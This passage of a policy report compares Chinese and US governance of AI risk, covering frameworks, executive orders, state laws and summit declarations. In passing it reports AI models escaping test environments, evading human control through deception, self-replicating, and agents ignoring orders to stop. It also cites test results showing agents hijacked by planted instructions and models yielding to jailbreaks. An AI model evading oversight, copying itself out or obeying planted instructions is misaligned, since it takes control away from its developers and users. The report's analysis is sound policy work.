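One reason to think the change is real is that TC260 released all three frameworks at a domestic cybersecurity event. Sheehan and Singer point out that version 2.0 was launched there a week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different initiative. They judge that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. The Party also has a selfish reason to worry, since an AI system outside human control would be outside the Party's control. Xi Jinping also said, two months before version 3.0 appeared, that AI should "always remain under human control", and TC260 repeated the phrase.

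The opposing view is that China can talk about extinction to gain a place in international discussions while its binding rules remain about content. TC260's stated purpose for version 1.0 of the framework was to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote agreement among governments and international organisations, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). All three versions include an English text. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) presented version 2.0 to English readers of a Chinese state newspaper as a guide for the whole world. CnAISDA is also directed at foreign audiences.

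The domestic reading seems stronger for the frameworks and the foreign one for CnAISDA. Neither reading shows how far officials would go, because a government can sincerely warn its own companies about a danger and still not want to slow them down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) suggests that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which would explain why they forbid so little despite writing so much about loss of control.

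A binding rule would be better evidence because it would burden Chinese companies. It would have to apply to any sufficiently capable model, including one that a company uses only internally. Outside testers would check whether the model gives useful help with weapons, carries out serious cyberattacks or evades attempts to stop it. If the model crossed a published threshold, the CAC could forbid the company to release it or keep using it until the company fixed the problem. Someone would also have to define loss of control, because Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing.

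The risk-grading standard, the life-cycle standards or the comprehensive AI law could each contain such a rule. If one did, and the CAC then held back a popular Chinese model because it gave too much help with a virus, it would be hard to argue that the concern was only for show. The absence of a rule would be weaker evidence for the opposite view, because officials may still be waiting. But if the comprehensive law sets detailed duties on political content and includes only a general sentence about human control, the sceptics will have the better case.

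## What the US government means by AI safety

For almost fifteen months, the United States had a federal rule on catastrophic AI risk that bound private companies. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued that October, required companies to report what they were building but gave nobody the power to stop them. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

### Biden's order

The order sets out eight principles. The first is that AI must be "safe and secure", which means testing systems before use and dealing with the most pressing dangers, including those involving biotechnology and cybersecurity. Separate principles cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Under this division, a hiring program that rejected black applicants would be a civil rights problem, not a safety problem. But the order does not separate these categories very carefully. Its definition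 of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws, mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and the first principle also promises labels for AI-generated content.

The reporting duties were much narrower than the principles. They applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The White House gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

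Finding out what a model can do takes testing, so the order used computing power as a temporary substitute. It required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and how it did in red-team tests, including tests of whether it could help with biological weapons or replicate itself.

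Biden's order required a company to submit these reports even if it never offered the model to the public. The Chinese filing rule exempts such models, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can block a launch, which the Commerce Department could not do under Biden's order.

### "Security" replaces "safety"

Three days after the repeal, Trump signed an order directing officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan. He also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", so from its first week the new administration cared about what models output.

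When the AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI kept the institute's work of testing models by voluntary agreement, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to check foreign models for backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and to oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. The last task would be awkward for a joint agency, because CAISI is the American office best qualified to work with it.

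In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guidance on AI risk. It also asked CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks and to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan supported research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, so federal policy still addressed loss of control.

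The Trump administration has dropped the word "safety" and some of the risks it covered, but it still addresses at least one of those risks under another name. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving AI human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. The wording of the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), Trump's main order on frontier models, fits that description, since it never uses the word "safety". But the order is largely about what a powerful model could do to other people's computers, which is a safety problem by the distinction that Zhao borrows.

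### Neutrality as a condition of sale

On the day it published the Action Plan, the administration also issued an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The law firm DWT (2025) describes such orders as "purporting to prevent" woke AI. Trump complained that developers had built political views into their products. One example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. In the order, he calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", although AI researchers usually use "existential threat" to mean a threat of human extinction.

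Federal agencies may buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

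A vendor can meet the neutrality test largely through disclosure, such as by showing the agency the vendor's standing instructions to the model. If the model still breaks the contract after the vendor has had time to fix it, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

Someone still has to decide what counts as neutral. Suppose an official asks a model why two groups earn different wages, and the answer includes discrimination among the causes. Contracting officers might disagree about whether that answer is an accurate summary of the research or a dogma.

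### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in the autumn of 2025. The evaluation compared three of them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. It covered ability, cost, resistance to attack and political content.

| Measure | DeepSeek | American models |
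|---|---|---|
| Agent follows malicious instructions planted by an attacker | 12 times as likely | baseline |
| Answers openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
| Repeats inaccurate or misleading Party narratives | 4 times as many | baseline |
| Cost of reaching the same results | baseline | 35% less (GPT-5 mini) |

NIST explains that in the first test, the attacker's instructions were meant to pull an agent away from its user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The figures for both kinds of attack come from tests of R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model.

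The political result looks smaller in absolute terms. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 matched misleading Party narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes these as "politically sensitive questions", so the share in ordinary use would presumably be lower.

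Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the report a political hit piece and pointed out that it had found no backdoors or spyware. His criticism applies more to the announcement than to the measurements. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI, but a list of weaknesses in one company's models can't prove that much. Still, an agent that attackers can easily hijack is a problem for its users wherever it comes from, so Chinese testers would have good reason to want the same measurements.

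The political test is harder to defend as neutral measurement. It checks for Chinese government narratives that the US government considers misleading, so a model that repeated every official American claim could get a perfect score. CAISI's later work on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is more informative because it compares languages. NIST reports that the model is heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This suggests that the censorship is aimed mainly at readers of Chinese, which weakens the case for treating it as foreign influence on Americans.

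### The "voluntary" review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the administration began to want to examine such models before their release. Some officials publicly proposed an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. In May Trump called off a signing ceremony for an executive order because he disliked the draft. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, according to PBS, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409. The main change cut the government's time with a model from 90 days to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), though some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

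The review starts with a classified test of a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If it will be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model. The government also helps to choose those partners. The White House rules out in the order using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

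Only cyber ability counts towards the threshold, so the review would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking. Biden's definition would have covered such a model if it was good at designing biological viruses or at evading human control.

Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June, Commerce applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon rather than an agreed test. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

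*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that companies now effectively need permission. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. The argument is strong for that summer, when the government took one company's models off the market and the next company did as officials asked. It is less clear that the system will last. The Congressional Research Service points out that big developers could still decline to take part, and that the criteria might turn out too narrow or the 30 days too short.

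The details of the administration's framework for testing AI models are largely secret. The administration finished the framework in August but had not released it a month later, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. It later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) did report one detail, an exemption for lower-cost "open" models, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a joint agency could not test an American frontier model unless Washington changed the rules.

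CAISI has a modest role. The order gives the decision to the NSA and brings in NIST only as a consultant. The center has adopted the President's preferred term and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes an office with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, and critics fear that politics will affect the findings.

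The center's technical work continues and extends beyond hacking. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the center on a subject the government chose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that the test measures "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. About 30 frontier models got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. In November the center asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

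DualChem measures how much a model helps with something dangerous, which makes it much closer than the Chinese content test to what a joint agency would need. But Scale leaves the government to decide how much help is too much, and the government has not published a limit.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's abilities. He warned of loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

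Other Republicans refused for different reasons. House Speaker Mike Johnson feared that China would overtake the United States during a pause. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, since they needed nobody's permission. He also suspected them of worrying about lawsuits. Sacks is right that a company can pause on its own, but it may lose customers to one that does not, which is why Amodei had addressed governments too.

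Later that month, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reports that by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

Trump and his officials treat particular models as dangerous, mostly because of hacking, and want early access to them. They see the pace of AI development as a danger only when China is moving faster. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Trump considered his own leadership and regulatory authority enough protection. On this view, a joint agency could usefully share warnings about hacking but should not slow anyone's AI development.

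### The states fill the gap

Binding American law on catastrophic AI risk now exists only at the state level. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same month and requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

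The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to work with Congress on a national framework that would override them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order also told federal agencies to challenge state rules (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The best-known challenge so far is to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it by Musk's company xAI. But a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, and it is unclear whether the frontier laws would survive a final version.

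This would weaken an American negotiator's position. The state incident reports contain the kind of information that the warning line agreed with China in September could use, but they go to state officials, and the President has not promised to keep the laws that produce them.

### Do both governments control what models say?

The neutrality order resembles Chinese censorship of chatbots in some respects, but the resemblance weakens on closer examination. A Chinese official criticised for that censorship could still cite the order, with some justification, as evidence that Washington also tells companies what their models may say.

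The order binds federal agencies and affects companies only when they sell to those agencies. In it, Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A company could therefore lose a federal contract over its chatbot and still sell it to everyone else. The Chinese measures apply to any service offered to the public, whether or not the state is a customer. In practice the difference may be smaller, because a company that wants federal business might train one cautious model for all its customers.

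In their AI rules, both governments name ideas they dislike. Trump's definition of DEI includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, while China's list includes separatism and subversion. But an American developer can keep a political judgment in its model by making it visible to the user. A Chinese chatbot that argued for Taiwanese independence would fail its tests even if the developer disclosed the position. The American rule is also about what developers deliberately build in, whereas Chinese testers grade the chatbot's answers.

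The US and Chinese rules differ most in their penalties and in what a company can do about them. A vendor that breaks the US neutrality rule gets time to fix the model, and at worst loses a customer and pays for the model's removal. It can also argue in court that the government is punishing speech, though US courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what a model writes. A Chinese company whose model gives answers the government does not allow cannot sell it, and its practical remedy is to retrain the model and resubmit it.

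The pre-release review is a better basis for the comparison because it affects what the whole public can use. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and the order's threshold concerns only hacking. But outsiders cannot rule it out while the framework stays secret. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit that had no basis in statute. However, courts can act only if someone sues, and a company that has nominally volunteered, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, may prefer waiting twelve days to suing.

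CAISI tested DeepSeek's models for Chinese Communist Party narratives in their answers. The United States did not ban the models for those answers, so the test is far from censorship. But CAISI was treating the political content of a chatbot's answers as a national security issue, which is also the Chinese government's reason for controlling it. If American negotiators asked a joint agency to look for "malign foreign influence", they would find it hard to object when the Chinese delegation proposed its own list of content to look for.

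## Where the two lists of risks overlap

Chinese and American officials have written about all seven AI risks in the table below, so none is listed as "expert opinion only" or "absent". For each country, the table gives the strongest kind of document that deals with the risk, as of December 2026. It leaves out general criminal law, because both countries already forbid murder, hacking and fraud whatever tools the criminal uses.

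| Risk | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and nuclear misuse | Official guidance | Binding law in some states, federal guidance |
| Cyberattack | Official guidance | Binding law in some states, voluntary federal review |
| Loss of control | Official guidance | Binding law in some states, federal support for research |
| Deepfakes and fraud | Binding law | Binding law on sexual deepfakes |
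| Political content | Binding law | Binding only on what federal agencies buy |
| Employment | Binding law on apps that manage workers, guidance on job losses | Official guidance |
| Discrimination | Binding law | Binding law in some states |

The two countries' binding rules for companies cover nearly opposite parts of the list. China strictly regulates political content but only advises companies about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. American states have binding rules on those three dangers. California's SB 53 counts a disaster as catastrophic only if it happens in certain ways, such as when a model gives expert help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack without real human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

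The two countries' entries in the lower rows are less alike than they look. According to Sheehan and Singer, political content is the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and privacy, discrimination and labour play only a "supplementary role". *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly argues that China classifies AI systems mainly by their power to shape political discussion, not by the harm they might do to individual rights. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that TC260 warned of "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor" in version 2.0 of its framework, but the framework is only guidance. The American AI Action Plan calls for retraining and for research into AI's effects on work.

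American federal documents aren't mainly about catastrophe either. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 of them, dating from January 2020 to January 2026. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation came up in 160, cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 112, and discrimination in 87. Only 38 mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, and only 10 of those discussed it in any detail. The count includes proposals as well as laws, so a failed bill counts the same as a statute. An AI model classified the documents.

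U.S. state politicians seem to have similar priorities. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 44 percent of reports by state AI committees discussed misinformation, while 13 percent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals. Yet California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on catastrophic risk, so how often reports mention a risk doesn't reliably predict whether a government will regulate it.

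### Earlier searches for common ground

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by officials and leading experts. They searched in Chinese for the usual term for artificial general intelligence, then for related terms such as "existential risk", and ran similar searches in English. In both countries they found people worried about intelligence explosions and about AI escaping human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. US Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too serious to ignore.

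Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements acknowledging extreme risks, and they say their search was not systematic. The statements they found show that some influential people in each country were worried, but not how many, or whether their governments would act.

The most informative source is a set of requirements for generative AI that TC260 published in early 2024. It told companies to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also told them to suspend any user who made three forbidden requests in a row, or five in a day. A company could check whether it had suspended those users, but it had little way to check whether it had been careful enough.

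*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, is the more systematic study. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards and company papers. They read the documents in the original languages and tagged 430 passages by the risk or remedy each discussed. They graded an overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed in part but with important differences, and weak if most of it expressed different ideas or priorities. Two researchers graded each overlap separately, then settled disagreements by discussion.

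| Overlap | Risks | Ways of managing them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting interested groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, lack of explainability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on data and chips, liability, pilot schemes |

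The two countries agree most about ordinary product quality. That agreement is useful for trade but hardly needs a new international agency. The "dangerous capabilities" category matters much more to a joint agency, and its moderate grade is an average of very different results. Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and some on cyberattacks. They found limited Chinese concern about AI persuasion, and much less discussion of self-replication in China than in the United States.

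The study's main finding is at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. This leaves out the biggest disagreement, political content, because none of the eight risk categories covers it. The researchers do mention elsewhere that Chinese tests concentrate on politically sensitive material.

The two samples also differ in who wrote them. Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but only 22 of the 189 American ones. The executive branch wrote 161 of the American passages, many of them in Biden's order. So in places the study compares Alibaba and Tencent with the Biden administration, which has since left office.

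Chinese policy on catastrophic risk has changed considerably since those documents. TC260 included chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 version of its generative AI requirements, then dropped them from a later draft. Its separate frameworks now discuss these weapons and loss of control. In 2024, Chinese laboratories knew about American tests for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted them systematically. Shanghai AI Laboratory has since published such tests, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that they show "closer convergence" with American and British ones.

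American federal policy has moved the other way on several of the same subjects. The moderate grade for licensing or registration relied on the reporting duty in Biden's order, which has been revoked. The new pre-release review might justify the same grade, but it is formally voluntary and covers only hacking. The overlap on bias has shrunk because the administration wants DEI removed from NIST's risk guidance. The overlap on labels for AI-generated content has shrunk too. Jiang quotes Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor in Beijing, who said in 2025 that China's labelling policy matched American and European practice, but the federal promise of labels had already ended when Biden's order was revoked.

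Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss tests for national security dangers and ways to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and criminals. They suggested leaving commercial product safety to technical standards bodies. That division still looks sensible, though much of the evidence behind it is out of date.

### Five test cases

Specific cases show more clearly than broad categories where the governments would disagree.

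| Case | Chinese classification | American classification | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Catastrophic risk, and also forbidden content | Catastrophic risk | How to test for it |
| An agent copies itself out of a test environment | Loss of control | Loss of control in state law, mostly a hacking problem in federal policy | How much it matters |
| A fake video sets off a bank run | Content security | Fraud | Very little |
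| A chatbot describes the 1989 Tiananmen killings | Content security | An accurate answer | Completely |
| AI agents run a mass persuasion campaign | Content security and national security | Foreign influence, or free speech | Whose campaign it is |

The pathogen case is the easiest to agree on, because terrorists threaten both countries. The danger has already come up in unofficial talks. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* builds on remarks that Colin Kahl made at a US-China dialogue on AI and national security. TC260's frameworks also warn of this danger.

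The two sides have tested for this danger differently. In a 2024 benchmark, CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese state, put hazardous chemicals under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. American tests have begun to measure uplift instead, meaning how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm. Suppose one model recites a textbook paragraph about how a toxin works, and another helps a user fix a failed laboratory step without naming a pathogen or asking what the experiment is for. A content test might fail the first model and pass the second, while an uplift test should do the opposite. Even if the governments agreed completely about the danger, they could therefore disagree about which model to withdraw.

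American and Chinese models have both got around the limits of test environments, so neither government can treat escaping agents as the other's problem, even though Trump and Xi talk about loss of control very differently. TC260 added a separate appendix on agents in version 3.0 of its framework. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained on state television that agents' actions in virtual space can now affect the physical world (陈, 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*).

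Neither country has a rule that clearly covers an AI escape in which nobody gets hurt. California's law makes a loss of control reportable if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer reportable only in some circumstances. If an agent copied itself to a rented server and then did nothing, the developer might not have to report it. China's guidelines on agents are not binding.

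In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) wants companies and researchers in the two countries to share safety information directly. She cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. With that many, a warning line between governments would be of little use unless developers first told their own government when a model escaped.

The two governments would describe the bank-run case differently but would probably respond in similar ways. Chinese officials would call the video false information that threatens social stability, and American officials would look for fraud or market manipulation. Both would want to stop the video from spreading and catch whoever made it. American policy on this risk seems thin. Experts consider finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and targeted manipulation, but Hung and colleagues found that only 20 percent of the federal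 documents covering that risk mention the sector.

A bank run set off by an AI-faked video could easily exceed the billion dollars of damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. It probably still wouldn't count, because the law lists specific causes, and a person using AI to fake a video is not among them. An agency limited to catastrophic risk would have to decide whether a large enough financial loss qualifies regardless of its cause.

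The governments would disagree much more if the video were real. Footage of a genuine queue outside a bank could start the same panic. A Chinese regulator could still treat a chatbot that passed on the news as a threat to stability, while an American regulator would have little reason to act against an accurate report.

No common test of what chatbots say about the Tiananmen killings could satisfy both governments. In June 1989 Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, while clearing pro-democracy protesters from central Beijing. The Chinese authorities do not allow chatbots to say so, while a chatbot that denied it would fail the US government's "truth-seeking" test for federal contracts. But neither government needs the other's help with this, since China can already control its own chatbots and block foreign ones. A joint agency could leave the subject out without making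 anyone less safe from a virus or an escaped AI agent.

The persuasion campaign is the hardest case. Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that can move public opinion, and a researcher quoted by Jiang lists "cognitive confrontation" among the familiar topics of Chinese AI safety. American companies disagree about how to treat the danger. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of abilities it tracks as possible sources of severe harm. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list that September, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Hung and colleagues found that only nine of the 684 federal documents mention the risks of agents interacting with each other, and only one does so in detail.

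Both governments would object to a hidden campaign run by the other, but they would disagree about which campaigns are harmful. If American activists used agents to persuade Chinese readers to demand elections, Beijing would call it subversion and Washington would probably call it free speech. If the Chinese government used agents to persuade Americans that Taiwan belongs to China, Washington would call it malign foreign influence, while Beijing might say it was correcting foreigners' mistakes.

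A definition that did not depend on what the agents post might cover part of the problem. It could be based on whether they pretend to be people, whether they hide who runs them, and whether anyone can shut them down. The two governments might still argue over the first two tests, since each might want to run hidden campaigns of its own, but they would have much less reason to argue over the third. If the agents kept posting after their operator ordered them to stop, that would be a loss of control, whatever they were posting about Taiwan.

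## Summit declarations: who signed and who refused

International declarations show which concerns from its own laws and standards a government will endorse alongside other countries. Since 2023, China and the United States have each accepted several multilateral texts on AI and stayed out of at least one. None of the texts is a treaty, and "signing" at the summits has meant little more than letting the host add a country's name to a list.

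The table leaves out declarations on military AI and statements that the two governments made only to each other.

| Text | United States | China | Wording on catastrophic risk | Reason given for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | |
| UN resolution led by the US, March 2024 | Proposed | Co-sponsored | Accidents and "malicious actors" | |
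| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Weapons, evading oversight, self-replication | China: none known |
| UN resolution led by China, July 2024 | Joined consensus | Proposed | "Potential risks and challenges" | |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | None | US: none officially |
| UN resolution creating a panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | A panel to assess AI's risks in general | |
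| UN vote on the panel's members, February 2026 | Against | For | Not applicable | US: UN overreach, sovereignty |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | None | |
| G20 ministers' statement, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Not among the reported subjects | |

### The four summits

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists both China and the United States as participants. The participants agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned "issues of control".

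The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main texts. Ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that China was absent because the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting the next day. At that meeting, 27 countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which has the most specific wording of any text in the table. The ministers recognised that a model might "meaningfully assist" terrorists and other non-state actors in getting chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission. They hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris.

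China took part in the Seoul talks but did not sign, as The Independent reported. China does not seem to have publicly explained why.

In Paris in February 2025, the two governments reversed positions. China signed the summit statement, along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while the United States and Britain refused. The statement (AI Action Summit, 2025) contains no thresholds and does not mention weapons or loss of control. In one short passage, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity".

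Britain thought the statement too weak. It told the BBC it agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and a better answer to "harder questions around national security", according to *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign for a similar reason.

Washington declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the US government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit suggests other possible reasons. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and said that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian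 censorship". He also said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, was even blunter, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to the White House text of *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He also advised countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". Fortune (2026) reports that the United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, which came out late on Saturday, although most people had expected it on Friday.

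The declaration adopted at the AI Impact Summit (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety", so it is easy to see how the United States and China could both accept it.

### At the United Nations

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American proposal, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote. China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), also without a vote. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries get the skills, equipment and technology to use AI. Fortune (2024) reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and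 praised the American role in the second.

Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI. The Biden administration did not block the Chinese one, although it calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase Beijing could easily use against American chip controls.

In August 2025 the Assembly set up two bodies: a scientific panel of 40 experts, which publishes a yearly report on AI's opportunities and risks, and a Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI policy. The resolution creating them passed by consensus, although Trump was president by then. American diplomats could have demanded a vote. They did so that same day on a resolution about the Commonwealth of Independent States, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

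Six months later the United States demanded a vote on the list of panel members. The General Assembly approved it by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The Republic reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the American complaint that the panel and the dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China wanted the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

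China took the same position at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. Its ambassador there, Jia Guide, said the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI and should concentrate on capacity-building, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention weapons or loss of control, which is consistent with the advice the Qiushi essay gave four months later to begin with less sensitive subjects.

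### The second half of 2026

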